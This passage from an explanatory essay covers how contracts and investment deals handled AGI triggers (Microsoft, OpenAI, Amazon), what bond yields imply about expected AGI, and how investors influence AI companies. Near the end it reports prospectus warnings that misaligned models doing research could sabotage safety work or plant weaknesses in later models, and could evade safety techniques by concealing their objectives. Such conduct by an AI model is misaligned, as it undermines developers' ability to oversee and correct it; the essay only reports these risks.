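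Microsoft would have lost the same $132 billion, but it owned roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI after the restructuring. If OpenAI had kept the money, Microsoft's share would have been worth at most $36 billion. Microsoft therefore still had good reason to hope for a late verdict, though less than if it had only been a licensee.

### April 2026: fixed terms

OpenAI (2026) announced the current terms on 27 April. Its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap that the companies did not publish. Willison took the quoted words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. That is the natural reading for the licence and the payments, but the announcement does not cover Microsoft's access to research methods, so outsiders can't be certain that every part of the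 contract has stopped depending on AGI.

OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments to Microsoft early, and in return got a limit on them and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft lost its exclusive rights and the possibility of collecting payments after 2030. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI for sales on Azure and kept a licence that a declaration of AGI cannot shorten. Under the announced terms, neither company now gains or loses anything if someone declares AGI.

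### Why the companies dropped the trigger

The best-supported explanation is OpenAI's deal with Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud business became the only outside cloud selling Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. On the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed, and that basic API requests arising from the Amazon partnership would still run on Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

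That arrangement lasted two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that the companies began new negotiations because Microsoft thought OpenAI's plan to sell on Amazon's cloud might breach their contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly settled the changes themselves.

The Amazon deal explains why Microsoft's exclusive rights ended, after which the AGI trigger affected much less. It doesn't explain why the companies also stopped tying the payments to AGI, since they could have let OpenAI sell on any cloud and still kept the panel.

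OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public is a plausible reason for that second change. OpenAI filed a confidential draft prospectus about six weeks after the change, according to Fortune's *We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it* (2026). For example, a company that pays Microsoft 20 cents of every dollar of revenue and keeps 25 cents as profit before tax would keep 45 cents if the payments stopped. Public investors would have had to guess when a panel's decision might nearly double the company's profits, whereas they can include a 2030 end date in a valuation. The only evidence for this explanation is the timing, since the companies mentioned flexibility and certainty in their statement but not a listing.

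Foley's colleagues at the research firm Directions on Microsoft suggested other motives. Wes Miller thought the amendment might distract regulators worried about customers being locked in to Microsoft. David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI while working more with Anthropic. OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, and the amendment as announced didn't reduce that backlog. Both motives could explain why Microsoft accepted a non-exclusive licence, though they have less to do with AGI.

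### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon invested $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). The other $35 billion of its investment also depended on future events, and GeekWire described the conditions using Amazon's filings.

Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it chose. If OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing and notified Amazon, Amazon had to buy them within four weeks of the notice or five business days of the public prospectus, whichever came later. It also had to buy them within five business days of a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition is redacted in the public filing. The commitment would expire at the end of 2028, or sooner if the two companies ended their collaboration agreement.

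The filing is consistent with the hidden event being AGI, as many people assumed, but also with OpenAI going public, launching a product or meeting a revenue target. Shortly before the deal, The Information had reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. Its three sources were describing terms still under negotiation, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Republic World's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment May Depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). LiFO's *Amazon*, drawing on the Financial Times, instead gave the launch of an innovative product as an example of the conditions.

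Altman appeared to deny the AGI reports on the day of the announcement, telling CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden event wasn't AGI. Taken literally, though, his statement rules out only deals that end at AGI, as Microsoft's exclusive rights did, and not a deal under which Amazon pays more at AGI.

Amazon has now paid the full $50 billion. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, but gives no reason. According to LiFO, OpenAI received the final instalment in the last week of July, although neither condition had been met.

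The dates suggest that Amazon was not forced to pay, at least at first. The hidden event would have required it to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, but it bought them in instalments weeks apart. OpenAI's confidential filing in June didn't force the purchase either, because Amazon's deadline would have come only after a public prospectus. Amazon had commercial reasons to pay early, since OpenAI had agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years, and Amazon could buy at February's share price. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November, shares that cost $35 billion would be worth about $51 billion.

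Investors can make funding conditional without tying it to AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. Investors use such terms to avoid paying for progress that never happens, and a stock market listing or a sales target leaves much less room for dispute than AGI.

### Verification, incentives and fixed dates

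A good trigger is an event that an outsider can confirm and that neither side can bring about just by describing things differently. A stock market listing qualifies, because anyone can check whether the shares are trading. It is harder to make AGI a good trigger. A board that decides whether its own company has reached AGI has an interest in the answer, and a profit test gives the company a reason to adjust its prices, spending and forecasts. Independent experts remove the board's conflict of interest, but they still need a definition that both sides accept.

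Nadella's test of 10 per cent growth in the world economy would be almost impossible for either company to manipulate, but it would favour Microsoft because it would be met very late. An AI might do most office work for years before enough businesses used it to produce that much growth, and Microsoft would have kept its rights throughout.

With $132 billion depending on the date of a verdict, even small ambiguities are worth disputing. A company could sensibly spend up to $1.3 billion on lawyers and experts to raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. The other side would have the same reason to spend, and most of both sides' efforts would cancel out.

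Fixed dates and sums avoid this, but they don't serve the original trigger's purpose. OpenAI had wanted to prevent a single profit-seeking company from controlling AGI, so the 2019 terms reserved it for the non-profit. Under the 2026 terms, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032 however powerful they become, though the licence is no longer exclusive.

Even with fixed dates, the contract's value to Microsoft still depends on when OpenAI builds AGI. Microsoft can sell it for four years if OpenAI builds it at the start of 2029, but the licence will have expired if that happens in 2033. Microsoft's shareholders still have to guess which is more likely, but the two companies no longer have to agree on whether OpenAI has built AGI.

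## What bond and share prices say about AGI

Economists have tried to work out from market prices when investors expect AGI. Many of them look at government bonds rather than AI companies' shares, because share prices also depend on competition and profit margins. An inflation-linked US government bond pays a fixed amount of purchasing power on a fixed date, and its price depends mainly on how much investors want money on that date compared with today.

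A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures, so yields rise when prices fall. The yield on an inflation-linked bond is a real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.

### Why AGI should raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make people much richer or to kill everyone. In both cases people have less reason to save, because they expect either to be much richer later or not to be alive to spend their savings. When people save less, borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

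Someone who saves a dollar gives up a dollar of spending now and receives 1 + r dollars next year. Next year's money is worth less to them if they are impatient (ρ), if they might not survive (δ), or if their spending will have grown (g), because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. How much less depends on their aversion to uneven consumption (γ). If γ is 1, a person whose spending doubles values an extra dollar half as much, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. Saving one more dollar is exactly worthwhile when

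1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 – δ)

For small percentages, this is close to

real rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth)

The table uses the simpler formula with an impatience of 1 per cent and an aversion of 1.

| Case | Growth | Yearly extinction risk | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| Fast growth | 10% | 0 | 11% |
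| Explosive growth | 30% | 0 | 31% |
| Ordinary growth with a risk of extinction | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Actual rates were far lower. In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that the 30-year US real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 per cent, and that Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in 2021 at a yield of minus 2.4 per cent. They concluded that either investors thought explosive growth and extinction were both unlikely for at least 30 years, or bond prices were badly wrong.

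Halperin said in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that the 30-year rate had risen to 2.75 per cent by 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought this was still far below the rate that 30 per cent growth would imply. Even 5 per cent growth would be astounding for the United States, he said, but it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected it.

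### Testing the link between growth and rates

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of ten-year growth, using data from up to 89 countries. They found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, averaging 0.53. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, so other factors matter much more in ordinary times.

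The forecasts in the data changed only slightly from one survey to the next, so they are weak evidence about a jump from 2 to 30 per cent growth. If the real interest rate rose 0.53 points for each extra point of growth, that jump would put it at about 18 per cent instead of 31, which would still be extraordinary.

In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened people's lives also led them to save more and spend more on education. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but the evidence comes from individuals and doesn't show how a whole economy would respond to a risk of extinction.

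Growth might not raise interest rates if people still valued extra money as much once they were rich. Chow and colleagues accept that this could happen if people cared only about how their spending compared with everyone else's, or if companies kept inventing new things worth buying. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raised a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing in 2040 has good reason to save for it, however rich they expect to be.

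Uncertainty lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution when they can't predict their future income. If growth varies around its average, the formula has another term:

reduction in the real rate = ½ × aversion² × variance of growth

If growth has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the interest rate falls by 0.5 points when risk aversion is 1 and by 4.5 points when it is 3.

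Investors could expect rapid growth without high interest rates. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimated the growth that would justify the $380 billion that the five largest US technology companies spent on equipment and buildings in 2025. They arrived at expected long-term growth of about 7 per cent a year, with substantial risk. In their model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* pointed out that the implied boom is too large if companies are overbuilding or spending just to get ahead of rivals.

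### What a 30-year bond can reveal

Even without precautionary saving, low rates don't rule out a substantial chance of AGI. Suppose AGI might arrive in ten years and raise growth from 2 per cent to 10 or 30 per cent for the following twenty years. A bond that makes a single payment in thirty years would then be worth very little to people who had become so rich. But it would keep its full value if AGI didn't arrive, so a 25 per cent chance of AGI can reduce its price today by at most a quarter. For a thirty-year bond, a price reduction of a quarter adds only about one percentage point to the annual yield.

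The table applies the same formula to both outcomes and averages the bond's value.

| Chance of AGI in ten years | 30-year real yield if growth becomes 10% | 30-year real yield if growth becomes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 75% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 8.3% | 21.7% |

A real yield of about 3 per cent is therefore strong evidence against investors being nearly certain of explosive growth, but weak evidence against them giving it a 10 or 25 per cent chance. Nobody knows to within a percentage point what the yield would be if investors expected no AGI. If it would be 2 per cent, an actual yield of 3 per cent is consistent with investors giving explosive growth about a one-in-four chance.

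### Bond yields around model releases

Economists can avoid guessing the normal level of rates by measuring how yields change when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

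Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields for 30 trading days before and after each release, and also tried 15 days on each side. Many of these periods overlapped, so they used a regression to separate the releases. They then repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years, to see how often chance would produce a change as large as the one they measured.

Bond yields fell around the model releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. Yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 days before a release, possibly because some outsiders already had access to the model. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, Andrews and Farboodi found that random dates would produce such a result about 4 per cent of the time in the shorter window and 13 per cent in the longer one.

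They also used forecasts from the website Metaculus to check whether each release was good news about AI progress. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier at the time of 17 releases, and yields fell clearly around those dates. The forecast moved later at the time of the other 13, and yields did not change significantly. Unrelated news could have affected yields around a release. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping any single date made little difference to the result, but dropping two or three sometimes made it statistically insignificant.

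By the simple formula, a fall in yields means investors expect slower growth in consumption or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity. Assuming an aversion of 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release reduced expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions add up to 1.47 points for growth or 2.93 points for the chance of an extreme outcome.

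These totals are hard to believe. A yearly risk can't fall by 2.93 percentage points unless it was at least that high before, and such a risk would have added almost 3 points to real interest rates in 2022, when the 30-year rate was only 1.6 per cent. Andrews and Farboodi also call the estimates surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" based on an earlier version of the study, in which Andrews and Farboodi examined releases in 2023 and 2024. In the 2026 version, they conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the price of assets that have no direct connection to AI. Both versions report that yields fell, so the disagreement is about how to interpret the falls.

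### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Investors might expect AI to make the economy grow quickly while leaving many people worse off. Owners of AI companies would become richer, but people who live on wages might expect to earn less and so save more in safe bonds. In a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca, the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, according to Blockworks.

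Maresca had reached the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In that model, people expect the wealthiest to control the most AI labour, so they compete to invest before AI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent. Predicted interest rates therefore depend heavily on who receives the gains from AI and what people can do to get a share.

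Chow and colleagues considered unequal gains but thought they would matter less. The people who become rich have the most money in the markets, so Chow and colleagues expected those people's wish to spend early to have the largest effect on interest rates. They also doubted that an economy could grow 30 per cent a year without most people benefiting. But rich investors may save more as they get richer, as in a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero that Andrews and Farboodi discuss. That would lower interest rates even if everyone expected to consume more.

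Faster growth could also make US government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculated that tax revenue would rise much more than spending if productivity grew faster. An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of government debt by $1.3 trillion and, if investors fully priced it in, lower yields by about 0.7 points. About 0.013 points of extra growth would then be enough to explain the typical fall in yields around a release. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring US debt against default, which counts against this explanation.

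AI news may also change what traders expect from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, expects AI to reduce inflation by letting the economy produce more. If traders therefore expect the Fed to keep rates lower, an impressive new model could reduce yields without changing how much anyone expects to consume.

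More uncertainty about future income would lower yields because people would save more as a precaution. Less uncertainty about inflation or government finances could also lower them, because buyers would demand less extra return for holding long bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found little role for uncertainty about consumption, but their simple model treats all investors as one average person.

Who can use the model also seems to matter. Daniel Björkegren extended the study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) and found that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept under their control, but rose around releases of open-weight ones. Open models might spread the gains more widely, which would raise expected consumption for ordinary savers. They might also make a catastrophe more likely. Either belief would raise yields, so the result doesn't show which one investors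 held.

Christensen and Rudebusch examined whether AI could explain the rise in interest rates since 2020. They estimated that the real short-term rate investors expect five to ten years ahead had risen by roughly one percentage point. In the three-day periods around AI releases, this expected rate fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, so the releases can't explain the rise. News about the federal budget explained about a fifth of the rise, and they called the rest a puzzle. Their method would miss any belief in AGI that investors formed gradually between releases.

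Some investors, including the bond manager PIMCO, have drawn practical conclusions from this research. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* suggested that AI might lower real rates for several years even if it eventually raised growth. A large bond buyer with this view could push yields down after good AI news, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields would rise.

### AI shares as insurance

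Share prices are even harder to interpret. Shareholders might not keep the gains from AGI, as with SSI, and the first company to build it might not be publicly traded. Faster growth can also lower share prices in general by raising the interest rate investors use to discount future profits.

The earlier calculations of Anthropic's value kept the required return fixed while growth changed. Chow and colleagues argue that faster growth across the economy also raises the required return. Suppose dividends grow as fast as the economy, with an impatience of 1 per cent and an aversion of 2. At 2 per cent growth, the real rate is 5 per cent, and the earlier formula for price-earnings ratios gives a price of 33 times next year's dividend. At 10 per cent growth, the real rate is 21 per cent and the price is only 9 times the dividend. With an aversion of 1, the two effects cancel and the price doesn't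 change. A single AI company's share price could still rise if its profits grew much faster than the economy.

Investors might also pay a high price for AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which people buy AI shares to protect themselves in case AI takes away their income. The shares would pay most when their owners most needed the money, as house insurance pays after a fire.

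Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will halve an investor's spending, and that an extra dollar would then be worth twice as much to them. An AI share would be worth $100 in that case and $10 otherwise, or $14.50 on average. Because the $100 would come when each dollar is worth double to the investor, they would pay up to $19.50 for the share (0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $100 × 2), ignoring interest. Someone who assumed that the price reflected only expected profits would overestimate those profits by about a third.

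In the same example, a safe bond that pays $1 is worth $1.05, because that dollar is also worth twice as much to the investor if they lose their income to AI. Fear of losing income could therefore raise the price of AI shares and lower bond yields at the same time.

The insurance would work only if shareholders kept the gains. It would matter most to people who live on wages, but they have less influence on share prices than wealthy investors, who depend less on a salary. Insurance probably explains some of the demand for AI shares, but nobody has measured how much of Anthropic's share price comes from it.

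The evidence from model releases is inconclusive. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or in Nvidia's share price. If good AI news made investors expect more profit or want more insurance, Nvidia's share price should have risen. But it varies so much from week to week that a modest effect would be hard to detect with only 30 releases.

### Why traders may not correct the price

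Chow and colleagues argued that anyone who expected AGI soon could profit by borrowing at low rates or by betting that real rates would rise. The bet on rising rates would have done well, since the 30-year US real yield was about 3 per cent by August 2026, according to Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). A rise in the yield from 1.6 to 3 per cent cuts the value of a 30-year bond with a single payment at the end by about a third. That profit doesn't show the forecast of AGI was right, because rates can rise for other reasons.

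Betting on AGI is difficult even for an investor who correctly expects it. If AGI is fourteen years away, interest rates may fall for years before they rise, and a fund that borrowed to bet on higher rates may have to close in the meantime. The bet also has to pay off before AGI arrives, because the winnings might be worth little afterwards. The investor therefore needs other people to change their minds before then, so prices can stay wrong for a long time.

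### The rise in yields in autumn 2026

Bond yields rose steeply in 2026, and investors who expect AGI soon could see this as the signal they were waiting for. The ordinary ten-year US yield, which includes expected inflation, was below 4 per cent in late February and reached 5.36 per cent on 7 October, according to Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026). It fell to about 4.8 per cent in early November and rose again to near 5.09 per cent by 17 November.

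Much of the rise had near-term causes rather than expectations of distant growth. The war with Iran disrupted oil supplies, inflation was higher than expected, and traders expected the Fed to raise its rate in December. Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread* (2026) reported that in the week to 13 November, the two-year yield rose 0.35 percentage points, the ten-year 0.30 and the thirty-year 0.26. This pattern fits news about the Fed's next few decisions, whereas news that AGI would transform the economy in ten years should move the thirty-year yield most.

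Real yields also rose, at least until August. Reuters attributed the rise to heavy borrowing by governments and by companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. NDTV Profit's *Global Bond Rout Deepens* (2026) reported that AI companies might borrow about $500 billion through bonds in 2027, more than the roughly $430 billion of US government bonds with maturities of 20 to 30 years. The AI companies' borrowing reflects a belief that data centres will earn a profit, which companies could hold without expecting 30 per cent growth.

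When AI shares fell in October, bond yields fell too. The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) reported that the ten-year yield dropped 0.17 percentage points in a week while the Nasdaq 100 index lost 5.5 per cent. Investors may have expected AI companies to borrow less, expected slower growth, or moved money from shares into safer bonds.

After another fall in AI shares in November, Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, tried to separate the effects of government borrowing and AI borrowing on long-term yields. He looked at the yield that bond prices imply for a ten-year bond bought ten years from now. Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street’s true fears about U.S. debt* reports that this yield didn't fall with other yields, which Brooks took as evidence that government debt was keeping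 it high. The federal deficit had reached $1.99 trillion. His test is useful evidence against the idea that current AI borrowing explains long-term yields. It is weaker evidence against the idea that expectations of AGI explain them, because investors could lose faith in today's AI companies and still expect AGI to raise growth between 2036 and 2046.

The part of the autumn rise that AGI could explain is small. In August the US government paid 5.22 per cent on 30-year bonds, and the real yield was about 3 per cent. By early October the 30-year yield was around 5.6 per cent. If expected inflation hadn't changed, the real yield would have risen to about 3.4 per cent. In the earlier table, raising the chance of explosive growth from zero to 10 per cent has the same effect, but a somewhat larger deficit or a few hundred billion dollars of extra borrowing could do the same.

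## How investors' expectations change what AI companies do

The investors who fund OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike bond traders, might be able to change when AGI arrives, because both companies need outside money to keep training models. Investors can attach conditions to that money, or pay less for new shares when they dislike a decision. Their influence is often hard to isolate, since competitors, the founders' beliefs and a shortage of computing power can all lead a company to the same choice.

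### SoftBank's condition for OpenAI

SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 and made part of the money depend on a change in OpenAI's legal structure. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank and its partners would pay $10 billion at first and another $30 billion by the end of the year. SoftBank could reduce its contribution if OpenAI hadn't finished restructuring by then. According to Verdict, the investment would have fallen to $20 billion.

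OpenAI therefore stood to lose $10 billion if the $20 billion minimum applied to SoftBank's $30 billion part of the round, or $20 billion if it applied to the whole $40 billion. The reports don't make clear which it was, but Tom's Hardware reported that $10 billion was at stake, which fits the first reading.

The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Information reported that SoftBank's board approved the last $22.5 billion expecting the restructuring to succeed and make a stock market listing possible. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the end of December that SoftBank had completed the payment.

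The right to sell ordinary shares may have mattered more to SoftBank than the end of the cap on returns. SoftBank bought at a valuation of $300 billion, so even if OpenAI had limited its return to ten times its money, the limit would not have affected SoftBank until OpenAI was worth more than $3 trillion. A listing would let SoftBank sell long before that.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to restructure. It expected to need far more capital, and large investors prefer conventional shares. It would probably have restructured eventually without SoftBank, but SoftBank's deadline pressed it to settle with Microsoft, whose approval it needed, before the end of the year.

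### Choosing products and customers

Anthropic has long sold mainly to businesses. In 2025 Dario Amodei said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* that most of the company's revenue came from businesses that built its models into their own products. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited this early focus with much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI.

OpenAI serves many consumers, but in 2026 it cut back side projects, including its video generator, Sora. Investors waiting for OpenAI to go public had reason to welcome the cuts. So did its engineers, because generating video takes a lot of computing power that they could use for other models. The cuts alone don't show whether investors' expectations or the need for computing power mattered more.

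Anthropic never built a video generator. According to the draft prospectus quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company gave up "commercially attractive" image and video models to keep its computing power for research and safety. That choice may not have reduced its profits. For example, if a dollar of computing earns $3 when programmers use it and $1.50 when people make videos, an investor who cares only about profit would make the same choice.

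A few large customers may influence Anthropic's products more than its shareholders do. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reported that five customers supplied a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Sales through large technology partners made up 47 per cent of 2025 revenue. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so their influence comes from what they buy, sell and supply.

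### Using AI to do AI research

Investors who expect AGI have a strong reason to back the company that will build it first. Anthropic increasingly relies on Claude to speed up its research. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude produced more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Favaro and Clark thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors.

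Anthropic's prospectus identifies risks in using its models for research. The models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", according to a passage quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the prospectus as saying that such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a further warning that progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

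Mowshowitz concluded from the full filing that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's claims in the risk factors quoted above are weaker. It describes AI-driven research as something it already does and can't fully check, and says it might be unable to train competitive models if it can't get enough computing power or uses it badly.

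Even a modest advantage in research speed could be valuable. If two companies start level and one works 20 per cent faster, it will be 2.4 months ahead after a year. A lead of that size could decide who earns the profits, based on Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of how quickly an ageing model loses its profit margin. But rivals use AI for research too, so a company's lead depends on how much faster it works than they do.

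Any company in that position would want to automate its research, even without outside investors, but investors let it do so on a large scale. Most of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, research and internal work, which bring in no immediate revenue from customers.

### Warning investors about catastrophe

Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Anthropic warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act largely on its own. Models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they are safe. The whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic accident.

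The length of the list is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Disclosure also helps protect a company if shareholders sue after something goes wrong. Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity, which is far more alarming than a statement that it could.

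Mowshowitz thought the filing downplayed the danger, treated most problems with controlling AI as ordinary engineering and made Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, investors may have affected the tone without asking for anything, because Anthropic was writing for people it hoped would buy shares. But investors didn't stop Anthropic from publishing the warning. Byron Deeter, whose firm Bessemer Venture Partners has invested in Anthropic, praised the disclosures after the draft leaked, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*.

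Anthropic also told investors that campaigning for AI safety could hurt the business, though it expects to keep campaigning. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company warned of possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions.

In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of them, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

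An investor worried only about profit would probably have preferred a compromise, so the refusal is good evidence that the founders' convictions can outweigh the pursuit of profit. But it put fairly little revenue at risk, so it didn't test those convictions very hard. Government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, or under $350 million of the $35 billion it took in over the year to September. Other federal action can cost far more. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions.

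### Slowing down together or alone

The Miami Herald reported that three days after Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus in June, the company published a report arguing that the world should keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI joined him. Ten days later Anthropic released what it described as its most powerful model yet.

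Amodei had asked for the industry to slow down together, so the release is less inconsistent with his call than it looks. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will adopt its other proposals for pacing development only if the whole industry does.

Anthropic's safety policy used to promise more than it does now. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes an earlier version that included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a separate chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

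A rough calculation shows why shareholders might tolerate a delay shared with competitors but oppose pausing alone. If every future profit arrived three months late, a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose about 2.4 per cent of its value at a 10 per cent required return, or $35 billion. If it paused alone and permanently lost a tenth of its future profits to competitors, it would lose $150 billion. The $35 billion figure is somewhat too low for Anthropic, which would still have to pay for computing power on the original dates.

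That doesn't show that Anthropic holds its position because of investors. A founder who didn't care about the share price could also refuse to pause alone, reasoning that a less careful company would take the lead.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both held models back. Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model particularly good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave up sales by doing so, although it was also short of computing power and might have struggled to serve everyone. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI held back a new model in late September after the model did badly in safety tests. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and still raising money, so it had good reason to want the revenue. Investors' need for growth evidently doesn't decide every release, though an unsafe model could also cost investors a lot of money.

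OpenAI's postponed listing is weaker evidence. The Los Angeles Times linked the delay to Sam Altman's safety concerns, but Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, noted that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 before the September debate began. OpenAI also risked a lower valuation if it listed sooner.

### Who can overrule shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI each have arrangements meant to stop shareholders from putting profit ahead of the company's mission. The table shows the scope of the main ones.

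| Arrangement | What it can do or block | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status, at both companies | Lets directors choose safety over profit | Force them to make that choice |
| Founders' share, at Anthropic | Defeat mergers and shareholder proposals, and decide three board seats | Choose the other four directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, at Anthropic | Elect and remove four of the seven directors, and request outside reviews of risk reports | Vote on general shareholder matters or manage the company |
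| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove OpenAI's directors, and stop a model's release through its safety committee | Make investors supply more money |

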